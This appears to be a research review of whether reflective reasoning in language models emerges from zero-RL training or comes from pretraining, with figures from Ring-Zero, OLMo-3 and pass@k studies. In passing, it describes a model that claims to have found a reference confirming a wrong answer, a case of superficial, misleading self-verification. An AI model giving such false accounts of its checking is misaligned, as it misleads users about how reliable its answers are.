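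The researchers also trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, the version already tuned to follow instructions. Its accuracy on CV-Bench rose from 55.64% to between 63% and 69%, depending on the settings, which is higher than VisualThinker-R1-Zero's, but its reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". Zhou and colleagues regard this as a failed replication because they were looking for longer reasoning with an "aha moment". The run is just as informative about what the reward favoured as the one they count as a success.

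### A trillion parameters

In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group and three universities reported on zero RL at a much larger scale in *Ring-Zero*. They trained Ring-2.5-1T-Zero from a base model with a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for any one token. They also trained a related model with 104 billion parameters.

The first stage resembled DeepSeek's run. The model produced 16 responses to each mathematics question. Each response earned one point for a correct answer and another for the right format. At first a program checked the answers. When the problems became harder and correct answers could take many forms, another language model compared each answer with a reference solution. The researchers raised the response limit from about 4,000 to about 64,000 tokens, doubling it every 800 steps.

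Tang and colleagues also changed GRPO's clipping, which drops some tokens from an update. They kept every token and limited the size of its contribution instead. They did this to amplify tokens that the base model seldom produces, since it rarely writes out step-by-step reasoning. If the first useful "wait" is a rare token in a correct response, this method should reinforce it faster than DeepSeek's did.

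The researchers then used self-distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on its own output. They sampled several responses to each question, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model identify and remove redundant text, including repeated verification. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the edited traces. Next, they ran a second stage of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and with a change to stop long responses from carrying extra weight. In a third stage, the model learned to work within short, medium or long token budgets.

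| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion parameters, first stage | 71.2% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| 1 trillion parameters, first stage | 89.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| After self-distillation | 92.3% | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| Second stage | 93.5% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Third stage, long budget | 93.2% | 91.0% | 91.4% |

Only the first stage is strictly zero RL, because the later ones start from a model that has imitated worked traces, even if they are its own. The researchers also deliberately edited out some of the checking, which makes it harder to interpret how much the final model checks its work. Scores rose by three to four points after self-distillation, which suggests that the model didn't need all of the checks it had been writing. But the procedure also filtered out wrong answers and removed numerical errors that had built up during the first stage, so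 those changes may explain some of the gain.

Tang and colleagues report that the trillion-parameter model learned to verify its own work spontaneously, along with other habits such as trying several approaches in one response. In their example of self-verification, the model calculates the volume of liquid in a cylindrical tank lying on its side, 20 feet long and 8 feet across, filled to a depth of 2 feet. After working out the volume, it writes that it is "looking up similar problems" and compares its result with the standard formula. Then it writes "Wait", returns to an earlier integral, and concludes that all its methods agree. Its answer, 320π/3 − 80√3 cubic feet, is correct. These are real checks by this report's definition, but they confirm an answer the model had already reached, so the example can't show that checking made a difference.

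Another of their examples includes what reads like a check but isn't one. The question asks how many triangles there are in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in. After a long attempt to count them, the model gives an "educated guess" of 20. It then writes that it has found a reference to a similar problem with the same answer, and concludes "So yes". The correct answer is 110. Each triangle has one horizontal side, one vertical side and one side on the diagonal, so choosing one of the 11 horizontal lines and one of the 11 vertical lines fixes the triangle, except in the 11 cases where the two lines cross on the diagonal. Tang and colleagues use this response to illustrate "context anxiety", where the model rushes to an answer as it nears what it takes to be its token limit. The response also shows superficial reflection, since the model cites a source to confirm a wrong answer.

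The researchers chose these examples, and they don't report how often the model verifies its work or how often the base model did. Their claim that self-verification emerged therefore lacks the before-and-after comparison that Zeng and colleagues made for Mistral-Small-24B. They say that early training uncovered new abilities, because the model's success rate over 1,024 attempts rose before it levelled off, but this measures problem-solving, not reflection.

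They are also more cautious about where the behavior came from than the word "spontaneously" suggests. The model sometimes writes that it is having a "brain fart" or that it will "wing it", and they suspect that it picked up these phrases from internet forums in its pretraining data. They add that zero RL can only build on what pretraining supplied. The model may have inherited the casual phrases and learned to check its work on its own, but nothing in the report shows whether the two have different origins.

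The smaller, 104-billion-parameter model is arguably more revealing. Tang and colleagues say they had to add a hand-designed reward to get it to structure its responses and verify its work, and that the larger model didn't need one. They present this as evidence that scale makes hand-made guidance unnecessary. It also means that the outcome reward alone didn't produce the behaviour they wanted in the smaller model. They don't describe the extra reward or say how often the smaller model verified its work without it.

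Size can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral-Small-24B is much smaller than either model and began to verify its work when rewarded only for correct answers. The two teams may have defined verification differently. The base models also differed in their training data, which could matter more than size.

### From a growth curve to a cause

The timing of events in a training run can rule out some explanations. For example, DeepSeek's longer response limit can't have caused uses of "wait" that came before it. Identifying the cause is much harder because accuracy, response length and reflection usually rise together. In the Mistral-7B-v0.1 run and Zhou and colleagues' run on the instruction-tuned model, accuracy rose without any visible growth in reflection, so at least some of what training adds must come from something other than reflection. To find out how much reflection contributed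 in the other runs, researchers would have to change one part of the training and compare the results, or interfere with the reflections.

A growth curve is even less informative about where the habit came from. Suppose verification rises from almost nothing to half of all responses over 100 training steps. If the base model verified its work in 1 response in 100, the odds of verification would have to grow by an average of 4.7% per step. If it did so in 1 response in 10,000, the odds would have to grow by 9.6% per step. On a chart from 0% to 100%, both curves appear to start at zero and end in the same place, so telling them apart requires a large enough sample from the base model before training.

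## What base models do before reinforcement learning

Researchers began taking such samples within weeks of DeepSeek's report. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to base models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Meta. They drew eight responses to each question at each of ten temperatures, or 40,000 per model. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a low temperature, a model nearly always writes its most probable token.) They then listed the phrases that suggested reflection and checked them by hand. This list left out "wait", as did their later one.

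The Qwen2.5 models wrote phrases such as "recheck", "rethink" and "try again" more often than any other family. Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B wrote similar phrases, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote none. Without any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also corrected itself on a question that an early replication had used to illustrate its "aha moment". This supports Zeng and colleagues' objection to replications that start from Qwen2.5.

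The count of zero for Llama-3.1-8B is less certain. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues counted again with their list of fifteen phrases and found that Llama models often wrote "think again". Their February list may have been incomplete, as they had warned, or the phrase may have appeared in text that wasn't an attempt at the question. Zeng and colleagues' results for the same model also suggest a low but nonzero starting level.

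### DeepSeek-V3-Base

The February audit didn't include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For their March paper, Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions using DeepSeek's template. They report "a decent amount of self-reflections" and print three examples. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, the model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In a problem about a dog-walking business, it fails to find a valid solution and decides to check for an error. In the third, a trigonometry problem, it uses "Aha!" to introduce a new identity and doesn't go back over any earlier step in the printed lines.

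The count behind these examples includes a question as reflective if at least one of its eight responses contains a reflection that both the phrase list and a second language model detect. This makes reflection look much more common than it is in a single response. If 1% of responses contained a reflection, about 8% of questions would qualify, and at 5% about 34% would.

DeepSeek found that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, which is compatible with Liu and colleagues' examples from the base model. Suppose DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "wait" in one response in 1,000. Eight responses to each of 500 questions would then contain about four cases, enough to fill a figure with examples, while a chart scaled to DeepSeek's later totals would show a flat line near zero. Liu and colleagues' examples show that the model had done this before reinforcement learning, but not how much more common training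 made it. The phrase list can't be used to measure the change for "wait" because it omits the word.

The same researchers also put the questions to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which reflected more often than the base model. Its correct responses were also about eight times as long, averaging 4,965 characters compared with 621 for the base model. If responses grew by the same factor in DeepSeek's own run, its ten reflective words became slightly rarer per character, because their total count rose by less than that. "Wait" probably became more frequent per character, because its count started so close to zero.

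### Steering a model towards reflection

A model might be able to reflect but rarely do it, and counting phrases would then miss the ability. Three groups have looked for the ability in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A list of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers can look for a direction that separates activations just before a reflection from other activations. They can then push the activations in that direction while the model writes, which is called steering, and see what changes.

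*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares how often two models wrote a reflective phrase on MATH problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in about 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did so almost every time. DeepSeek trained the second model by distillation, which means it learned to imitate traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1. It had no reinforcement learning of its own.

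Before steering anything, Zhu and colleagues cut off traces from the distilled model just before a reflection and had the base model continue them. The base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% when left alone. But the distilled model had helped by writing up to the point where it would reconsider and by setting the tone with openings such as "Okay, so I need to". Even with this help, the base model usually did not reflect. The 18.6% therefore measures how often it responds to these cues.

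To find a direction, they recorded activations at the token just before a reflection, often a full stop. They averaged these and subtracted the average for similar tokens with no reflection in the next 100 tokens. The difference is a vector, v. During generation, they replaced each activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv⟨h, v⟩

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h already points along v. The change multiplies that component of h by 1 + α‖v‖². A positive α therefore exaggerates whatever leaning the activation already had, and a small negative α weakens it.

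With a positive α, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem math test, rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its average response grew from 1,294 to 2,671 tokens. Appending the word "wait" to short responses produced even longer responses but raised accuracy only to 46.0%, so the vector must do more than add the word. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the same model's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 14.8%. The comparison did not measure how often the steered models reflected, so the vector may have encouraged careful working in general.

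Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model's activations before a reflection form a separate cluster, and they treat this as strong evidence that the ability to reflect comes from pretraining. One might object that some separation would be expected anyway, because these activations determine the next word and the researchers selected them by that word. The clusters are clearest in the last layers, where the network is closest to choosing the word.

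In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction that exists in the base model but does nothing there. They used Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another distilled model. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then ran the same traces through the base model and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32, about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack. They subtracted the overall average activation to get a vector derived entirely from the base model.

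When Ward and colleagues added this vector to the distilled model's activations, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector from the distilled model itself had about the same effect, and the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). But neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. They conclude that the base model already represents something relevant, perhaps a more abstract concept, and that fine-tuning connected that representation to backtracking.

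The experiment counts only "wait" and "hmm" as backtracking, so a base model that wrote "think again", the phrase Liu and colleagues found in Llama's responses, would score zero. The direction is also active in much of the text where no backtracking follows, so it can't be the whole mechanism. Because the experiment covers only one distilled model, it can't show whether reinforcement learning would make the same connection.

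### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, directly compared reinforcement learning with distillation. They studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series), four with distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, with both.

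For each pair, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that sorts the sentences of a trace into 5 to 15 categories according to their activations. Each category represents a kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. They then ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and marked every point where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they fitted a vector that made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token at those points.

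Finally, they had the base model generate text while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the program used the reasoning model's activations to select a category and added that category's vector to the base model's activations. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this hybrid closed. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 97.2%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap.

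Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base model and models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for distilled models. The cleanest comparison is between two models that both started from Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH-500, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 95.8% and the distilled model scored 97.5%, but the hybrids closed 60% of the gap to Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and only 15% of the gap to the distilled model. Hybrids that chose categories at random closed much less of the gap, and random vectors made the base model worse, so the improvement doesn't come from merely disturbing the activations.

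Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation changes the steps. If so, the distilled models in the two earlier studies are poor stand-ins for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Zhu and colleagues' comparison is also a problem because they treat Qwen2.5-1.5B as the base of their distilled model, while Venhoff and colleagues pair the distilled model with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics.

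The 76% covers every kind of reasoning step together, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery came from checking or backtracking. All four of the models trained by reinforcement learning also started from Qwen2.5, the family in which Liu and colleagues had found the most reflection before reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that the hybrid would do as well with a base model that rarely reflects. With the 7B and 32B models, the hybrids closed only 49–60% of the gap on the two harder tests, so training may have added something that the vectors couldn't reproduce.

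*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) provides similar evidence. It finds that RLVR improves a model's behavior by changing the probabilities of its outputs, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same. A model could therefore become more likely to respond to a mistake without becoming better at detecting it.

### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers have also looked for a base model's hidden abilities by giving it many attempts and measuring pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

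pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each try, a single try almost always fails, but pass@1024 is 64%. A large k therefore reveals solutions that ordinary testing would miss.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

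Their longest controlled run, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-style problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, shows how the two measures separate:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
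| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. Pass@256 barely changed during those steps, and most of its decline came later. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR methods of the time made solutions the base model could already produce more likely but added no new ones, so the base model limited which problems the trained model could solve. Distillation, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

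A model with hundreds of tries may guess the right answer, so researchers read the responses to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one response had sound reasoning. The pattern in mathematics also held for programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a reply from June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that the curves fall but dispute what this means. They point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps shifting probability towards a few favoured solutions and away from rare ones that the model needs for other problems. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even if the model learns to solve some new problems.

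Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of problems that the base model had solved no longer were. Part of this could be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training. They analyse this sampling noise separately, and they also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on following individual problems. When they trained only on questions with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

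Their full method, which gives most weight to such questions, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more solved. On two larger tests, the method matched the base model or beat it by only 0.2 points. So the drop that Yue and colleagues found is partly due to the training method, but there is little evidence that a better method greatly expands the range of problems a model can solve.

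Two other papers also argue that the base model does not set a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new solutions from smaller tasks the base model already solves, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for ordering the training problems. A February survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a compromise in which reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model can already do and may add new behavior near the edge of its ability.

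The largest test so far is Ring-Zero. In July 2026, Tang and colleagues followed Yue and colleagues' approach on their own trillion-parameter model and tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. Some of the early rise may have come from the model learning to write out its working, which the base model rarely did, and to give its answer in the required form. Even so, the curve contradicts any general claim that RLVR can only narrow what a model can solve.

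*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) is the most recent attempt to reconcile the two sides. According to the paper, models rely on features they already had and improve mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend the range of problems they solve, but it also makes them forget how to solve easier ones. Pass@k then rises when models forget little and falls when they forget a lot. On this account, the limit that Yue and colleagues measured in 2025 was specific to particular training recipes and test problems.

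### Why a solved problem is not a reflection

Yue and colleagues also say their experiments show that the base model already contains reflective behavior and every reasoning path the trained models use. Two correct Qwen2.5-7B responses in their paper illustrate why pass@k can't establish this.

In the first problem, the 900 residents of a town own various combinations of four items, and the task is to find how many own all four. The model sets up a correct equation, but makes an arithmetic mistake and gets a negative number of residents. It writes that there must be an error, tries again, fails again, and writes that it will take a different approach. It then returns to its original equation. This time it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when it adds the four ownership totals, and it subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, leaving the right answer, 73. A base model can evidently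 detect an impossible result and start over before any reinforcement learning, although in this case it also needed luck to reach the right answer.

In the second response, the model counts the ways to fill a grid with digits. It reaches the correct answer, 45, in five numbered steps without reconsidering any of them. Pass@k scores the two responses the same way. If a base model reflected in 0.6% of its responses, as Qwen2.5-1.5B did, about six of 1,024 tries would include reflection, and the problem would count as solved if any of the 1,024 reached the correct answer.

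Yue and colleagues' other evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, they found that the trained model's responses had no higher perplexity under the base model than the responses the base model tends to write itself. But one word barely changes an average over a whole response. If a response of 1,000 tokens contains one "wait", and the base model gave that word a probability of 1 in 10,000, the word adds ln(10,000)/1,000, or about 0.009, to the average negative log probability. This raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A response could therefore have typical perplexity even if the base model would almost never write "wait" at that point.

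## Where in training the word "wait" enters

A large sample from a finished base model can show how often it reflects. To find out when it began to reflect, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models together with their training data, and two groups have used them to follow reflection from early pretraining onwards.

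### Correcting planted errors during pretraining

The first study came from the company Essential AI in April 2025. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints ranged from 38 billion to about 6 trillion tokens of training, and all came from the main stage of pretraining, which used mostly web text.

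Base models seldom reflect on ordinary problems, so the researchers gave each checkpoint a question, a flawed solution and the word "Wait,", then let it continue. For GSM8K, they had DeepSeek-V3 turn each correct solution into a short Python program, introduce one error, and translate the program back into prose. The seven kinds of error included changing a starting number, altering a calculation, adding a needless step and leaving out a necessary one. They discarded cases where the error didn't change the final answer, which left 9,070 flawed solutions to 1,319 problems. They built similar tests for code, logic and trivia, six tests in all.

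In one problem, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The flawed solution calculates both costs but leaves the mechanic's out of the total. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, 353 billion tokens into its training, continued "What did I do wrong? I forgot to include the cost of the mechanic", and gave the correct total of $230. In another problem, the flawed solution's answer was that a delivery would need 0.0375 trucks. The same checkpoint wrote that this was not a whole number, but then rounded it to 0.037, which is not a whole number either.

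Both responses count as explicit reflection because both point to a mistake in the flawed solution. DeepSeek-V3 did the labelling. On 360 questions that people also labelled, it was right at least 95% of the time when it reported a reflection, but it missed between 24% and 39% of reflections, depending on the test. The true rates are therefore probably higher than the reported ones.

Shah and colleagues found at least one correct answer in 231 of the 240 combinations of test and checkpoint. This standard is easy to meet, because one correct answer among hundreds or thousands of questions is enough. They also count every correct answer as reflection, even if the response never mentions the error. But a model could have ignored the flawed solution, remembered the answer to a trivia question, or guessed on a logic task with only two options.

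Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six tests. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.86 for correct answers that pointed out the mistake and 0.01 for correct answers that didn't, so most of the improvement came with explicit reflection.

Some of this depended on the cue. Without any added words, later checkpoints still corrected more of the planted errors than earlier ones, but they did much better after "Wait, I made a mistake". Results with "Wait," alone fell in between, and on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K they followed a simple formula:

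accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of responses with explicit reflection, B is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is the share of responses without a cue that are correct and don't mention a mistake. When checkpoints reflected explicitly, they were about as accurate as when the cue stated that there was a mistake, and e grew during pretraining. The cue mattered because, after a flawed solution, the checkpoints assigned a higher probability to the matching wrong answer than to the right one. That gap narrowed with training and nearly closed in some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but the wrong answer always remained more likely.

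The models had more trouble correcting their own mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested this using only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, and added "Wait," after each wrong answer. At least one correction appeared in 154 of the 240 combinations. On GSM8K, the rate of explicit reflection rose with computing power (a correlation of 0.75), while accuracy was only weakly correlated with it (0.26). The checkpoints became more likely to write that something was wrong but not much better at fixing it, although the test deliberately used the questions that were hardest for them.

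Pretraining on web text is enough for a model to respond to a mistake when the prompt includes "Wait,". But the researchers supplied that word, so we can't tell from their results whether a checkpoint would ever write it unprompted. Shah and colleagues got similar results from Qwen2.5, a model family that almost never uses the word.

### Counting "wait" in 120 models

In October 2026, Kou and colleagues reported how often 120 models write "wait", in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens of their responses to MATH-500 problems. They treated the word as absent if a model used it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

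Eighteen of the models came from zero RL on nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, all of which lacked the word "wait". The word remained absent in 17 of the 18. Kou and colleagues report a median accuracy gain of 42.9 points over all 18 runs, but the individual scores they list give 42.9 for those 17 and about 41 for all 18. One of the trained models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scored 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

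The researchers fixed the counting rule before evaluating other groups' models. They later required released models to reach at least half their published accuracy in the researchers' own tests, after some had scored far too low. This excluded several runs, but including them would have changed the result only from 17 of 18 to 22 of 23.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from a base that didn't use "wait", 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, more often opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps". It wrote "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, which would have counted as present in the zero-RL runs. Some of the 14 also had reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, so the traces aren't the only difference between these models and the zero-RL runs.

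| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, zero RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, zero RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
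| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, released zero-RL recipe | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, released zero-RL recipe | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The two models made from Qwen2.5-32B are the clearest comparison in the table. They finished with similar accuracy, but only the one trained on traces wrote "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B therefore didn't need the word to use what it learned from reinforcement learning. The base model has two starting scores because the prompt templates differ.

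In Zeng and colleagues' Mistral-Small-24B run, GPT-4o's labels showed verification and backtracking rising from almost nothing to about half of all responses. Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the same trained model. Some were part of garbled text, and the few real uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer. If GPT-4o labelled the behaviour correctly, reinforcement learning made checking common in this model without the word that supposedly signals it. Zeng and colleagues' own example of a correction begins "let's try another possibility", which isn't on Kou and colleagues' list of alternative markers.

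Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the output of Qwen2.5 base models. Liu and colleagues had earlier found more reflective phrases in that family than in any other they tested, but their list of phrases did not include "wait". The two counts suggest that Qwen2.5 models use other words when they re-examine their work.

A low rate can also depend on the prompt. OLMo-3's base model writes "wait" about five times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, but only 0.03 times on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, when the prompt includes five worked examples. The 0.05 rule would therefore count the model as having the word on MATH-500 but not on MMLU-Pro. This is less of a problem for the zero-RL result, because Kou and colleagues tried one of the models, a Qwen2.5-7B run, on five more tests and found at most three uses of "wait" on each.

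### The run in which the word appeared

General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B-Base is the exception among the 18 runs. The base model produced "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model produced it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, or about once every 3,400. Most uses begin a self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." When the researchers changed the sampling, the rate varied between 0.14 and 0.37 per 1,000 tokens but stayed above the threshold.

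Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned the word. Its developers had raised the share of reasoning and synthetic text late in pretraining, though they don't say whether this included reasoning traces. The word was rare in the base model's output, but it could still have appeared regularly during reinforcement learning. If a run sampled 512 responses per step, as DeepSeek's did, and each had about 850 tokens, a word this rare would appear about once per step. That is often enough for rewards to affect how often the model uses it, although whether the first updates make it more or less likely could depend on whether a single response happened to be rewarded.

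Other runs suggest that luck or the training recipe played a part. The same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base ended at 0.04, just under the threshold. Kou and colleagues also ran their own version of GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base. The rate climbed to 0.08 by step 100 and was still there at step 200. The run would have counted as a second exception if it had ended then, but the rate fell back to 0.03 by step 400.

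Zero RL rarely introduces "wait" in these models. In one run, though, use of the word rose more than a hundredfold from almost nothing, which is roughly what DeepSeek described.

### What OLMo-3 learned in mid-training

Kou and colleagues followed only one model family, OLMo-3, from pretraining through mid-training to reinforcement learning. At three points in the main stage of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 0.03 or 0.04. It rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later and much shorter stage on selected data, and to 4.94 after a final stage that mixed long documents with more of the mid-training data.

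Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that about 8.3 billion of the model's 100 billion mid-training tokens were synthetic reasoning traces from nine sources, including traces written by QwQ and Gemini models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote two of the sets specifically for OLMo-3. One of those two was meant to teach seven skills, including evaluation and backtracking, partly because Gandhi and colleagues had linked such habits in a base model to better results from reinforcement learning. One of the backtracking tasks was to start from an answer and work back to the original problem, which is different from abandoning a line of reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues say they included the traces to prepare the model for later training, including zero RL.

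This weakens zero RL as a test of where reflection comes from, because developers can now include examples of reflection in the base model's training data. OLMo-3 isn't unusual. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base were also pretrained on reasoning data, and both write "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens. The four base models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times, whereas Qwen2.5 hardly used it. If a model trained from one of these newer bases writes "wait" often, that shows very little about whether reinforcement learning can create the habit.

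The timing in OLMo-3 doesn't prove that the model learned the word from the traces. Mid-training also added mathematics, code and answers to instructions, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. Before mid-training, it may hardly have attempted the problems, so it would have had few occasions to reconsider its work. But greater ability can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B scored 50.4% in one of the tests without writing "wait" at all.

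A more direct test seems possible. Ettinger and colleagues trained on one of their earlier data mixtures with and without the reasoning traces and instruction data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. They compared the two models on benchmarks and found that the full mixture raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Counting "wait" in the two models' responses would show whether the word appears without these data, although it couldn't separate the effect of the traces from that of the instructions.

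Kou and colleagues also had people read samples of "wait" in context. The readers judged 2 of 27 uses from the main stage of pretraining to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 after mid-training. The mid-training share was below the 75% that the researchers had required to describe those uses as reflective. If the samples are representative, though, reflective uses rose from about 0.003 to 2.2 per 1,000 tokens, a larger increase than for the word as a whole, so other meanings of "wait" don't account for the rise.

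### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

The two released zero-RL recipes made "wait" more common where the base model already used it. MiMo's rate rose by about a third. OLMo-3's rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and was 12.4 in the final released model.

The training recipe mattered as much as the starting model. Kou and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base. The rate of "wait" ended at 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the released run. The missing KL penalty doesn't obviously explain the difference, since adding a small one raised the figure in their own run only to 0.97. Among responses that finished within the length limit, it was 1.13, so they call that result undetermined. Each recipe was run once from this base, and the comparison doesn't show which of the other differences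 between them was responsible. In a separate experiment, their GRPO recipe removed the word from a model that had just learned it through fine-tuning. Training with an outcome reward can evidently make "wait" more or less common.

More uses of "wait" don't necessarily mean more checks. Kou and colleagues compared OLMo-3's responses to one problem before and after the released zero-RL training. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, in sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764 tokens, and some of those uses only restated a value that was already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Across all responses, sentences beginning with "wait" shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common.

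The size of the increase also depends heavily on sampling. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while the base model stayed near 5. Some of those uses probably came from the model repeating itself in a loop, since 29% of the responses reached the length limit. But the word kept some connection with mistakes, since in a test with planted errors it still appeared more often after a wrong step than after a correct one.

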